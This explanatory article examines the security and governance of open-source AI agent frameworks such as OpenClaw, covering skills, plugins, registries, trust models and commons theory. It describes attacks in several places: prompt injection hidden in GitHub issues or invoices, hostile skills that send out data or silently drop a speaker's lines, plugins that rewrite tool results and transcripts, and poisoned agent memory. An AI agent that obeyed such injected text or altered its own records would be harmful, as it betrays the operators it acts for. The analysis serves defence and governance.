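# Security and governance of open-source AI agent frameworks that rely on community norms

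## How open-source agent frameworks are built and extended

An agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools, files, memory and messaging so that the model can carry out tasks, such as sorting a mailbox or fixing a bug, as well as answer questions. In an open-source framework, the developers publish the code under a licence that lets anyone read, change and run it. Most of these projects also invite strangers to propose changes to the code, publish additions for other users to install, and run modified copies of the whole program. This arrangement relies largely on community norms, which are written or unwritten expectations about conduct that people uphold through reputation, review and exclusion. When someone ignores the norms, users depend on backstops, which are technical or institutional safeguards that work without that person's cooperation.

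AutoGPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, made the idea widely known. The user typed a goal, and the program had OpenAI's GPT-4 split it into steps, carry them out with tools such as web search, and read the results before choosing the next step.

OpenClaw, the larger project today, began as a weekend project by the developer Peter Steinberger. Willison (2026) dates its first commit, or saved change to the code, to 25 November 2025 and counted 10,000 commits from 600 contributors less than three months later. The project was first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, as Adela recounts in *Star History Monthly Feb 2026* (2026), and a non-profit foundation now develops it. By 15 November 2026, its repository had 394,500 stars, 87,800 forks and 2,390 contributors, according to Trendshift's tracking page, *openclaw/openclaw* (2026). A late-October post quoted on the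 same page puts AutoGPT at 187,000 stars. Neither stars nor forks count users, since a star is only a bookmark and a fork is a copy of the code that often exists just to prepare a contribution. OpenClaw accepted 31,660 proposed changes in 61 days, or about 520 a day, which is a better measure of the load on its reviewers.

OpenClaw runs on the user's machine, takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps and works with almost any model. All Things Open's *OpenClaw* treats the model as an interchangeable module and the software around it as the product. This affects security because any caution a developer has trained into one model is lost when an operator (the person or organisation that runs an agent and gives it access and goals) swaps that model for another.

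### From a message to an action

Suppose an operator sends the agent a WhatsApp message asking it to find the March invoice in the downloads folder and email it to the accountant. OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent loop* describes what happens next. The message reaches the Gateway, the process on the operator's machine that handles every messaging channel. The Gateway works out which conversation the message belongs to, then sends the model a prompt containing OpenClaw's base instructions, a list of the installed skills, standing notes from the operator's workspace, the earlier conversation and the new request.

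The model can only return output, so it cannot open a folder itself. Instead, it can return a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here the first call might request a shell command that lists the files in the downloads folder. The framework runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A second call might attach the file to an email and send it. The loop continues until the model returns an ordinary reply, which the Gateway delivers to WhatsApp and saves. By default, a run can last up to 48 hours.

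The agent's behavior on the computer therefore depends on the text the model reads and the code that carries out its tool calls. An outsider who can alter either one can alter that behavior.

By default, OpenClaw runs shell commands without asking for approval. Its *Security trust model* assumes a single trusted operator and describes the absence of approval prompts as intentional. Operators can turn approvals on or run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and commands a program can reach. Without a sandbox, commands run with the permissions of the account that runs OpenClaw, which on a personal machine usually include access to the owner's documents and saved keys. Anyone the operator allows to message the agent can use those same permissions through it.

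### Skills, plugins and MCP servers

An extension is any third-party addition to a framework. The three kinds differ most in where their code runs and what it may access. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the format that OpenClaw follows, requires only one file, named SKILL.md. A plugin is code that runs inside the framework's process. The third kind is a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting models to outside tools.

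| Extension | Where its code runs | With whose privileges |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | In the shell the agent uses, on the operator's machine or in a sandbox | The operator's account, or the sandbox's narrower rights |
| Plugin | Inside the framework's own process | Those of the framework itself |
| Remote MCP server | On a machine that someone else administers | The server's own, plus any account access the operator grants it |
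| Local MCP server | In a separate process on the operator's machine | Normally the operator's account |

Plugins have more access than other kinds of extension. According to OpenClaw's *Plugin internals*, native plugins load in-process and can register tools, messaging channels, web routes and background services. They can also hook into the agent loop to add text to the system prompt, change or block a tool call before it runs, and rewrite a tool's result before it is saved to the transcript. A hostile plugin could therefore change both an action and the record an operator would later check. Sandboxing the agent's shell does little to prevent this, because the plugin runs in the Gateway, outside the sandbox.

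*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills from MCP by where the code runs, with MCP code on separately administered servers and skills running locally with the user's privileges. This is true of remote servers, but many MCP servers are programs that the operator downloads and runs on the same machine, where their code has about as much access as a skill's script. A remote server cannot read local files by itself, but it still returns text that the model then reads.

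### What a skill changes

A skill needs checking in two places, as a small example shows. The folder below holds one instruction file and one script that removes timestamps from a transcript.

```
meeting-notes/
  SKILL.md
  scripts/clean.py
```

The instruction file reads:

```
---
name: meeting-notes
description: Turn a meeting transcript into short notes
---
When the user asks for notes on a meeting, run scripts/clean.py
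on the transcript. Then write up to five bullet points and save
them in the notes folder.
```

According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, the framework puts the name, description and location of each eligible skill into the system prompt at the start of a session. The model opens a skill's full instructions when a request seems to fit. The description is therefore in the model's context in every session, even if no request ever calls for the skill.

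Suppose the publisher adds "and email a copy to everyone who attended" to the last sentence. The agent will now send emails using a tool it already had, even though no code has changed. Or suppose the publisher edits only clean.py, so that it also drops every line spoken by one participant. The notes will omit that person's views, and the model is unlikely to detect the omission because it may see only the script's output. A reviewer would have to read both the prose and the code to catch both changes.

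Most skills contain no scripts. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 distinct skills and found at least one script in 44.1% of those on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, and in between 11.8% and 15.7% of those from their other sources. A skill without scripts can still cause code to run, because its instructions can contain commands that the agent runs in the shell. OpenClaw therefore warns users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them.

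When two skills share a name, OpenClaw uses the one in the operator's workspace instead of the one that shipped with the program. Newly installed skills go into the workspace by default, so a downloaded skill can override a built-in one.

### Registries that host and registries that index

Most users find extensions through a registry, a public site that hosts or lists them for others to install. ClawHub hosts the files that a publisher, who can be a person or an agent, uploads. Each upload creates a version record that nobody can alter afterwards, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*. Skills.sh, run by the cloud company Vercel, lists skills but leaves the files in their authors' GitHub repositories. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* calls it "a leaderboard, not a registry", and any public skill can appear on it once people install it. On 9 March 2026, ClawHub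 offered 18,412 skills and Skills.sh 86,800, according to Holzbauer and colleagues.

Both sites check what they list. ClawHub requires publishers to have a GitHub account of a minimum age, scans releases automatically, takes reports from signed-in users, and has moderators who can hide content or ban accounts, according to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*. Vercel uses a language model to check each skill after its first recorded install, and again whenever a later install shows that the contents have changed.

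When something goes wrong with a skill, ClawHub's moderators can withdraw the file from the place where users download it, whereas Vercel can hide the skill from rankings and search. The hidden page stays reachable by direct link, with a warning, and the files remain under the author's control. skills.sh's *Frequently Asked Questions* directs anyone with a complaint about a skill to open an issue in its author's repository, which helps little if the author is the attacker.

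Another weakness of indexing is that an entry can remain after the files it points to disappear. Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 skills that marketplace indexes still referenced although the files were gone from their repositories. They also identified seven abandoned but still-indexed repositories that an outsider could have taken over. Those repositories affected 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations. A host that keeps its own copy avoids this problem, but its fixed version records protect only users who stay on the version they examined, because an update fetches whatever the publisher has uploaded since.

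Operators can also skip registries. OpenClaw can install skills directly from a Git repository or a local folder, so ClawHub's moderators cannot block these installs by taking down a listing.

### Who can change what

People take part in a framework as maintainers, contributors, publishers or operators, and one person may have several of these roles at once. A contributor, which may be a person or an agent, proposes changes to the project's code, usually through a pull request. A maintainer reviews the request, and the released program does not change unless the maintainer accepts it.

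Maintainers can accept code into the project or release it, so a maintainer's mistake or bad faith can reach every user who updates. OpenClaw's maintainers include foundation staff, a Red Hat engineer and the head of a small firm, and some of them use AI tools to help review contributions, as they explain in GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). Maintainers usually check one another's work, and automated tests or outsiders who read the public history may also catch problems.

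A publisher can release an extension without a maintainer's consent. The extension goes to a registry, where the checks are mostly automated scans before installation and user reports afterward. Holzbauer and colleagues describe ClawHub as a site that curates and reviews uploads, but its documentation calls it open by default. The publisher cannot change the framework's code for everyone, but the extension goes directly onto the machine of each person who installs it.

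Operators have the most control over a single installation. They choose the model, give it access to accounts and files, install extensions and decide whether to use a sandbox. Because OpenClaw's licence permits modified copies, they can also remove any safeguard the maintainers wrote. OpenClaw treats the operator as the trusted party, so it gives no one else authority to check what the agent is for. That check has to come from outside the framework, for example from the company that supplies the model or from the law.

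### Prompt injection and supply-chain attacks

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because the model receives its operator's instructions and outside material, such as a web page or an email, together as text, and cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving an assistant that repairs code on GitHub. An outsider who could read the code and open issues, but not change the repository, could write instructions into an issue and wait for an owner, acting in good faith, to ask the assistant to deal with it. The assistant could then carry out the outsider's instructions with the owner's authority.

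A supply-chain attack reaches users through software they chose to install. The attacker might tamper with a release of the framework, a package it depends on, or a popular plugin. The hostile code runs because the user installed it, so the attacker doesn't need to fool a model.

Liu and colleagues point out that skills have the code-execution privileges of ordinary software extensions and are as open to hostile instructions as prompts are. A malicious skill can exploit both. Reviewers can't reject every skill that tries to steer the model, because steering the model is what skills are for. As Vercel says, "Skills are prompt injections by design." Its automated reviewer therefore checks whether a user could read the skill and understand what it will do. Encoded commands fail that test, as does a bare instruction to download and run something. A plainly worded instruction to email the meeting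 notes to everyone who attended would probably pass, even if the person installing the skill never reads it. Vercel expects users to judge the publisher and read the contents themselves.

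## When community norms can protect shared software, in theory

Vercel's advice to judge the publisher and read the files leaves part of an agent framework's security to custom. Political scientists have long studied when custom is enough to protect something many people share. Elinor Ostrom (2010), in *Beyond Markets and States*, her Nobel lecture, summed up decades of research on fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users govern themselves. She first looked for specific rules that successful communities had in common, and gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. The lasting communities did share some broader features, which she called design principles. Four of them bear most directly on software:

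- People know who may use the resource and who may not.
- The users, or monitors who answer to them, watch the resource and one another.
- Penalties start very low and rise if someone keeps breaking the rules.
- Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.

Ostrom cites a review of more than 100 studies, two-thirds of which confirmed that robust systems had most of her principles and failed ones did not. That comparison can't show that the principles caused the success, but laboratory experiments come closer to testing this. In one series, eight people divided tokens between a private investment and a shared pool that paid less when the group overused it. The group would have earned the most by putting 36 tokens into the pool. Game theory predicted 64, and people who could not talk to each other put in even more. Groups that could talk, and chose to set up their own system of fines,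 earned 90% of the best possible return. Ostrom concluded that the pessimistic predictions roughly hold only when people can't communicate and don't know one another's reputations. An open registry full of new accounts can come close to those conditions.

### From fisheries to software

Copying software does not use it up, so the comparison with a fishery needs adjusting. Zhou and Ianchenko (2026) compare the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, to a river that people pollute in *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles*. Contributors add flaws, by accident or on purpose, and the community tries to keep them out. Maintainers responsible for different parts of the kernel check proposed changes and pass the good ones up to Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator.

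In 2021, the Linux kernel's leaders found that University of Minnesota researchers had been submitting bugs on purpose. They banned everyone using the university's email addresses and decided to reverse all its earlier patches. The community could exclude the offenders because they shared an institution it could identify, but the ban also covered people there who had no part in the research.

Schweik and English (2013), in *Preliminary steps toward a general theory of Internet-based collective-action*, applied Ostrom's framework on a much larger scale, using data on 174,333 projects on SourceForge, then a leading host for open-source code, and 1,403 survey responses from developers. Most projects had one to three developers and ran on unwritten norms, with a "benevolent dictator" making the major decisions. This was true of both successful and abandoned projects, so another of Ostrom's principles,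 that most people affected by the rules should have a say in them, fits software less well. Larger teams tended to adopt more formal rules. Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source*, similarly found that the governance files of 637 GitHub projects described more roles and actions over time.

Schweik and English counted a project as successful after its first release if it had produced three meaningful releases that at least a few users found useful. A project could meet this standard even if every release contained a planted flaw, so their results explain how volunteers keep working together but not how projects keep attackers out.

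### Which roles meet the conditions

An agent project meets Ostrom's four conditions to very different degrees for the people who take part in it.

| Role | Clear membership | Monitoring | Graduated sanctions | Cheap dispute resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | A known group | Other maintainers and readers of the public history | A warning, then loss of the right to accept code | Discussion with other maintainers |
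| Contributor | Anyone may propose, but only maintainers may accept | Review before release | Rejection, closer review, then a ban | Discussion on the pull request |
| Publisher | Anyone with an account the registry accepts | Mostly automated scans and user reports | A hidden listing, then a ban where the registry hosts accounts | Moderators on ClawHub, the author's repository on Skills.sh |
| Operator | Anyone with a copy of the code | Little or none, because the agent runs on a private machine | Exclusion from the community, but not from the software | No project forum with power over the operator |

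Publishers are the hardest case for a community, because their code reaches users' machines without a maintainer's review.

Graduated sanctions also work better when a first offence does little harm. Neighbours can give a farmer a warning for taking too much water one week, but a warning comes too late if a publisher's first skill has already copied saved passwords. Ostrom's theory mainly concerns people who are tempted to take too much from something they also want to preserve, as the farmer does because he needs the canal next year. Many attackers have no such stake in the registry.

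### Reputation and disposable identities

Reputation deters people who expect to return and want others to trust them when they do. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this as a repeated game between randomly matched players. If both players cooperate, each gets one point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets two points and the other loses one. If both cheat, neither gets anything.

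Suppose that nobody can change names and everyone can see how each player has behaved. The players can then agree to cooperate with everyone except a person who broke the agreement in the previous round. That person regains good standing by cooperating for one round while the other player cheats. A cheater therefore gains one point in the current round (scoring 2 instead of 1) and loses two points in the next (scoring −1 instead of 1). Cheating benefits only a player who has less than a 50% chance of still being in the game for that next round.

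Players who can change names freely can escape the penalty by cheating for two points, coming back as newcomers and cheating again. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where a few players are malicious or make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment at first. Honest newcomers get this treatment too. An open-source project can impose dues by giving new contributors only small tasks, and ClawHub's minimum account age has a similar effect. Neither measure will stop an attacker who patiently builds a good record before misusing it, a tactic called reputation farming.

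Attackers can also use many identities at once. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* studies networks that protect themselves by asking several participants to do or check the same thing, which fails if those participants are all one party. Without a central authority to match identities to parties, strangers can show that they are distinct only by doing something one party could not do alone, such as solving several hard puzzles at the same time. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can pass such a test as at least ten participants. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer to create any number of identities.

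Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If a community admits anyone whom three members recommend, an attacker who gets three accounts accepted can use them to admit more. In an agent project, one person could propose a change from one account, praise it from another and report from a third that it works well. A maintainer can still reject the change, but it can look as though several people have checked it. Language models make this deception easier because they can write the comments and patches that make each account look active.

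Researchers have found few ways around Douceur's result. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers and found that about half either proposed some form of certification or offered no solution. Certification need not reveal anyone's name. Ford and Strauss argue that accountability usually fails because people can discard their identities, not because they are anonymous. They suggest in-person events where each person receives one pseudonym. Friedman and Resnick propose certificates that give each person a single identifier per community, unconnected to their real name. They also consider entry fees, which make new identities costly but exclude some honest people. A one-person, one-account rule would make bans harder to escape, but it would not stop someone who plans to attack only once or who steals a maintainer's account.

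In *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, Brennan and Pettit (2004) argue that the desire for esteem still influences people who use separate online identities, even though changing a pseudonym can soften the effects of a bad name. Their argument fits long-standing contributors, who may value the reputation they have spent years building under one username. The desire for esteem offers much less protection against someone who recently opened an account to steal passwords.

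### Many eyes and limited hours

Open code may also be protected by the fact that anyone can inspect it. The programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known case for this in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), with the line "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". University course notes on the book quote his more careful version, which says that enough testers and co-developers will quickly find almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. Schweik and English found strong support for this idea over older theories that larger groups work less well, but they again measured continued collaboration, not security.

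The argument works best for accidental bugs. Thousands of people use a program in different ways, some of them notice a failure, and one recognises its cause. An attacker, however, tries to avoid visible failures. The altered meeting-notes script that drops one speaker's lines would still produce a tidy transcript, so ordinary use might never expose it. To catch it, someone has to read the code, understand it and suspect that it might be hostile. Publishing the code lets people do this but does not ensure that anyone will, and each reader may assume that someone else already has.

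Careful reading also takes time. Suppose, for illustration, that a project receives 200 pull requests a day and a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each.

200 × 20 minutes = 4,000 minutes, or about 67 reviewer-hours a day

If one person can review carefully for six hours a day, the project needs about 11 full-time reviewers to spend 20 minutes on each of its 200 daily requests. With only 20 reviewer-hours a day, it could spend six minutes on each request, or give 60 requests the full 20 minutes and leave 140 waiting. At OpenClaw's recorded rate of about 520 accepted changes a day, 20 minutes each would take roughly 173 hours, not counting rejected proposals. The actual time needed may be lower, because many changes are trivial and automated tests can do part of the work. But review time grows with the number of submissions, and an attacker can submit more with little effort.

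Projects can reduce the load by making it harder to contribute, but Raymond believed that every extra requirement drives contributors away. Schweik (2013), in *Sustainability in Open Source Software Commons*, advises leaders to keep rules lean and informal while a team is small and to formalise them as it grows. A second reviewer can also help, as long as the reviewer's account doesn't belong to the person who wrote the change.

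### The confused deputy

The harm from a missed attack depends on what the hostile code or text can reach. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file where it would save debugging information. The compiler also had permission to write to its own directory, which held usage statistics and the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The customer did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

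Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two parties and could not keep their permissions apart. It should have used the customer's permission to save the debugging output and its own to save the statistics. The operating system checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro use "ambient authority" for permissions that a program exercises without selecting which one to use. For example, when a program on an ordinary Unix system asks to open a file, the system allows or refuses the request based on the rights of the account running the program.

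An agent without a sandbox has ambient authority over much of its operator's digital life and takes in requests from many sources, including emails, web pages and skill instructions. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) therefore predicts that AI agents will greatly increase the number of deputies that attackers can confuse. In one respect, an agent is more vulnerable than Tymshare's compiler, which received the customer's file name as a separate input, because a model is open to prompt injection.

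A hostile skill can also bypass the model, because its script already has the operator's permissions. Hardy treats this as a companion problem, the Trojan horse. A malicious timestamp remover could do little more than spoil the notes if it ran in a program that could only read one transcript and write one file. With an agent's full account access, the same script could search private documents for saved keys, and the skill could include written instructions for the model to email them to the attacker.

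Hardy's remedy was capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant access to it. The customer would hand the compiler a capability for one output file, and the billing file would stay out of reach. The meeting-notes skill would likewise have access to only the transcript and the notes folder. Capabilities are one way to apply the principle of least privilege, which Miller and colleagues define as giving each part of a system only the rights its task requires. They help less when a task needs broad rights. An agent that answers email must be able to read messages and send replies, and a permission system cannot always detect whether a reply is the one the operator wanted.

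### Whether openness makes up for the risk

Defenders of open projects can accept all this and reply that openness also speeds up detection and repair. A user who notices something odd can inspect the code, show others what it does and publish a fix without waiting for a company to respond. The Linux maintainers could trace and reverse the Minnesota patches because they had a public record of every change. For an extension, one can express the issue roughly as:

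total harm = installations per hour × hours until removal × average harm per installation

As an illustration, if 50 people an hour install a hostile skill, it will reach 300 machines if someone removes it after six hours, compared with 3,600 after three days. Fast detection limits the number of machines affected. Narrower permissions reduce the harm to each machine, even when detection is slow. They matter most for harm that no one can undo, such as an attacker copying private documents. By contrast, a maintainer can reverse a code change, and an operator can replace a stolen key.

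Evidence would favour openness if it showed that outside readers usually catch hostile code before many people install it, that banned publishers seldom return, or that fixes reach most users before serious damage occurs. It would favour stronger backstops if it showed that victims discover most attacks only after losing something, that the same people keep reappearing under new names, or that planted code often passes review. The number of malicious extensions a registry removes is not enough to decide the question, because a high count could mean either good detection or many attacks. Researchers would also need to estimate how many the registry missed and how many people installed each one before its removal.

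## What projects' written rules require and whom they can sanction

Agent projects have written some of their norms into codes of conduct, contribution guides, registry policies and licences. Projects enforce most of these rules through something they control, such as a chat server, the right to merge code or a registry account. A person who needs none of those has little to lose by breaking the rules.

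### Rules for contributors

AutoGPT's *Code of Conduct* covers contributors, maintainers and users in the project's spaces, such as issues, code reviews and comments. It encourages respect, empathy and constructive feedback, and discourages harassment, insults, discrimination and offensive language. Anyone who sees a violation can report it to the maintainers, who may respond with a warning or a temporary or permanent ban. The code adapts the Contributor Covenant, a template that many open-source projects use.

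Its standards concern how people treat one another, and none of them concerns what code does. Someone who politely submits a hidden back door has broken none of them, although the maintainers can still reject the change. A person who runs AutoGPT at home to write scam emails is also outside the spaces it covers. AutoGPT checks code by other means, including a test system that starts eight agents with different jobs to examine a proposed change, according to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*

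OpenClaw's contribution guide sets rules for code, mostly about its quality. In an early version, OpenClaw asked contributors to run the automated tests, limit each pull request to one subject and explain the change. It welcomed AI-written code if contributors labelled it and stated how thoroughly they had tested it. These are conditions for accepting a change, so the usual penalty for ignoring them is that the change is rejected.

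Few people could enforce the rules. OpenClaw listed Steinberger as "Benevolent Dictator", the arrangement Schweik and English found on most SourceForge projects. One maintainer, known as Shadow, handled all community moderation along with the Discord chat server and ClawHub. Becoming a maintainer takes much longer than becoming a contributor. Applicants must show earlier pull requests and write the application without AI, and OpenClaw adds people "slowly and deliberately". These requirements are a form of the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe, and a patient attacker could meet them.

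Some contributors are AI agents. *The Clawtributor* (Kip, 2026), a blog post by Kip, an agent that runs on OpenClaw for Ben Welsh, describes Kip's first accepted change, which stopped long names from running into the next column of a settings page. Kip also received the "Clawtributor" role on the project's Discord server. Maintainers can close an agent's pull requests or block its account, but this deters misconduct only if the agent's operator cares about the account. Welsh has put his name to Kip's work, so Kip's record reflects on him, but an anonymous operator could open another account after a ban.

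### Rules for publishers

ClawHub's rules address harmful software much more directly. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans extensions whose main purpose is abuse, deception, unsafe execution or rights infringement. Its examples include account takeover, fake invoices and covert monitoring. It also bans disguised install commands, undeclared demands for private keys, and instructions to download and run a script that users have no clear way to review.

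The meeting-notes script altered to drop one speaker's lines would break the rule against misleading users about what an extension can do. The instruction to email the notes to everyone who attended is harder to classify, because the instruction is visible to anyone who opens the file. A moderator would have to decide whether the publisher had described the skill honestly and whether the people involved had consented.

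ClawHub also bars publishers from flooding search results with near-identical listings, inflating download counts or switching accounts to evade a ban. It can hide or delete a listing, block its installation, revoke the tokens that let a publisher's software use the site, and ban repeat or severe offenders. It does not promise a warning first when the abuse is obvious.

ClawHub has automated part of this process. Under the current version of OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, the site checks publishers daily for signs of abuse. A publisher who reaches the threshold for a possible ban can receive an automatic warning with a deadline. If the publisher is still over the threshold at the next eligible scan after the deadline, ClawHub may act against the account without further review. An earlier version of the document had no such step. Warnings with deadlines are better suited to a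 publisher who posts hundreds of empty listings than to one who steals credentials on the first day, but moderators can act directly in severe cases.

Enforcement can also hurt honest publishers. Under OpenClaw's early documentation, a skill would be hidden automatically once more than three users had reported it. Four alert users could quickly hide a malicious skill, but one person with four accounts could also hide a competitor's skill. ClawHub could ban people for abusing reports, and moderators could restore the listing. Automated flagging also causes errors. OpenClaw reported that about 460 of the more than 700 moderation issues its team closed in one month of 2026 were appeals from authors whose skills it had wrongly flagged.

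An extension can also be dangerous without being malicious. OpenClaw's *Security* page for ClawHub directs anyone who finds a flaw in a third-party extension to its publisher or source repository. ClawHub does not repair other people's code, so if a publisher has abandoned a skill, users may have to fix it themselves or stop using it.

The official MCP Registry, which lists tool servers for many agent products, has looser rules. Its *Moderation Policy* provides for removing illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work. Servers with security vulnerabilities can stay, as can adult content, which ClawHub bans. The policy advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The registry leaves closer checks to package sites such as npm and PyPI, which host the code, and to other catalogues that reuse its list.

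When maintainers remove a server from the MCP Registry, they usually mark its entry as "deleted" but leave the description available to other software, so each catalogue that copied the entry must decide whether to drop it. In extreme cases they can erase the entry. The moderation policy provides for removing servers but does not list bans on publishers as a sanction. According to MCP Registry, publishers must prove that they control a GitHub account or web domain. This makes it harder to publish under another organisation's name, but an attacker can still register a new domain.

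### The MIT licence and modified copies

OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, a widely used open-source licence. It lets anyone use, copy, change, distribute and sell the software, provided that copies include the copyright notice and the licence text. It also disclaims any warranty. The licence doesn't forbid any uses or withdraw permission from people who use the software to cause harm, so a fraudster who runs a modified OpenClaw on a private server complies with it.

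A fork's developers can add safeguards as well as remove them. NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw together with a protected environment called OpenShell, and Microsoft has built a business agent called Scout on OpenClaw's code, according to OpenClaw. A licence that banned harmful uses would give the copyright holders grounds to sue violators, but it would probably influence companies like these more than an anonymous criminal, who already risks prosecution for fraud. A stricter licence for future versions would not change the terms for copies people already have.

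The skills may be even freer to copy. One ClawHub listing, for a skill that helps people publish other skills, uses MIT-0, which drops the MIT licence's requirement to keep the copyright and licence notice. If ClawHub removed an MIT-0 skill, anyone with a copy could still legally publish it elsewhere under that licence. ClawHub's rules forbid republishing someone else's work without permission, but MIT-0 grants that permission in advance. To remove a republished copy, moderators would have to rely on other rules, such as those against malicious code and impersonation.

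A copy of a project can include the original's rules, but the original's maintainers have no say over what the copy's owner accepts into it. For example, a copy of OpenClaw's contribution guide on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and software, still gives OpenClaw's email address for people who want to become maintainers.

The table below also includes SECURITY.md, the file in which OpenClaw explains which security reports its maintainers will act on.

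| Document | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Heaviest sanction | Does it apply to a modified copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT's code of conduct | Harassment, insults and discrimination | People in the project's spaces | Maintainers | Permanent ban | No |
| OpenClaw's contribution guide | Untested, unfocused or unlabelled AI-written changes | Contributors | Maintainers | Normally rejection | Only to changes someone offers back to OpenClaw |
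| OpenClaw's SECURITY.md | Nothing, as it defines which reports count | People who report flaws | Maintainers | Closure of the report | No |
| ClawHub's rules | Harmful or deceptive extensions and manipulation of the site | Publishers and people who file reports | Staff and automated checks | Ban and removal of listings | Only to what someone publishes on ClawHub |
| MCP Registry's moderation policy | Illegal content, malware, spam and broken servers | Publishers on the official registry | Registry maintainers | Erasure of the entry | Only to entries in the official registry |
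| MIT licence | Distribution without the required notices | Anyone who distributes the code | Copyright holders, through the courts | Copyright damages or a court order | Yes |

Of the documents discussed here, only the MIT licence binds people who distribute a modified copy elsewhere, and it does not restrict what they use the program for.

### What OpenClaw counts as a vulnerability

A trust boundary is the line between the parties or code a system trusts and those it must check or restrict. OpenClaw draws one around each Gateway. An earlier version of its guidance described a single user with a personal assistant inside that boundary. The current version allows "a single operator or a mutually trusting team". People who don't trust one another need separate Gateways, preferably on separate machines or at least under separate system accounts.

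By default, any OpenClaw agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can read the transcripts of every other agent on the same Gateway, including conversations with other users. OpenClaw does not treat this as a vulnerability, because everyone on a Gateway is supposed to trust everyone else. Operators can restrict this access.

One version of OpenClaw's security policy also places installed plugins inside the boundary. It gives them the same trust as any other program on the Gateway's machine and treats reading files or running commands as expected behaviour. A valid report must show that the plugin got around a protection, for example by loading without authorisation, and not only that it stole data. OpenClaw also tells operators to treat skill folders as trusted code and to restrict who can change them.

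An early version of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (SECURITY.md) excluded all prompt injection attacks, but the current guidance excludes only those that do not bypass a policy, a login check or a sandbox. Suppose a stranger hides instructions in an invoice, and the agent follows them and emails the owner's tax records to the stranger. The maintainers would close a report of this attack if the operator had allowed the agent to read those files and send emails. They would accept the report if the hidden instructions let the agent escape its sandbox.

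Two published cases show what has been treated as a vulnerability in OpenClaw. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-43571* (2026), an entry from Croatia's national computer emergency team, describes a flaw that let a malicious plugin in a workspace load in place of one that came with OpenClaw, without passing the usual trust check. Its severity score was 8.8 out of 10. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) covers a flaw in how OpenClaw limited the settings an agent could change. The maintainers rated it as high severity because they do not treat the language model as trusted. They replaced a list of forbidden changes with a short list of permitted ones.

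The labels can still confuse users. GitLab's *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026) gives a medium score of 5.3 to an advisory about plugins running commands, and recommends an upgrade. The advisory was meant to clarify that OpenClaw trusts plugins to do this. A user could easily conclude that upgrading stops a hostile plugin from running commands, but later versions still treat plugins as trusted code.

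A harmful plugin breaks ClawHub's rules even if it reveals no vulnerability in OpenClaw, and ClawHub's moderators can remove it and ban its publisher. OpenClaw's maintainers change the program to prevent the harm only if they classify the problem as a defect in their own code.

### The dispute over the trust model

Steinberger defends the model in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post for OpenClaw. He argues that nothing that can run tools, hold credentials and install plugins can be safe by default, and that a written model lets maintainers tell real defects from intended behavior. The maintainers had closed 746 of 1,309 security reports as invalid by 30 April 2026. Some were about the agent running commands or plugins executing code. Closing these quickly left more time for real bugs, and he lists fixes for sandbox bypasses, authentication errors and faulty approval checks.

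He also believes that critics test OpenClaw in ways its documentation warns against. His main example is *Agents of Chaos*, in which 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. By his account, they gave the agents administrator rights and broad shell access, disabled guardrails, used no sandbox, and presented the results as what ordinary users get. Part of this objection is weak, because OpenClaw's defaults leave the sandbox off and let the agent run shell commands without approval. Administrator rights and disabled guardrails are better reasons to say that the test did not represent a normal installation.

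The security company Palo Alto Networks argues the opposite in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026). It says OpenClaw has no enforceable boundary between untrusted material, such as web pages and third-party skills, and the powerful tools the agent controls. A line of text on a web page can therefore influence which commands the agent runs. The company also warns that an agent might save hidden instructions from a forwarded message to its memory and act on them a week later, when neither the owner nor a filter connects the action with the message.

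The two sides disagree most clearly about memory. The early SECURITY.md treated the agent's memory files as trusted and excluded reports in which an attacker planted text there for the agent to retrieve, on the grounds that anyone able to edit those files already had the operator's trust. In Palo Alto Networks' example, however, the attacker needs no access to the files because the agent saves the attacker's text during ordinary work. The early rule includes no guidance on how the operator should recognise a stranger's instruction among the agent's own notes.

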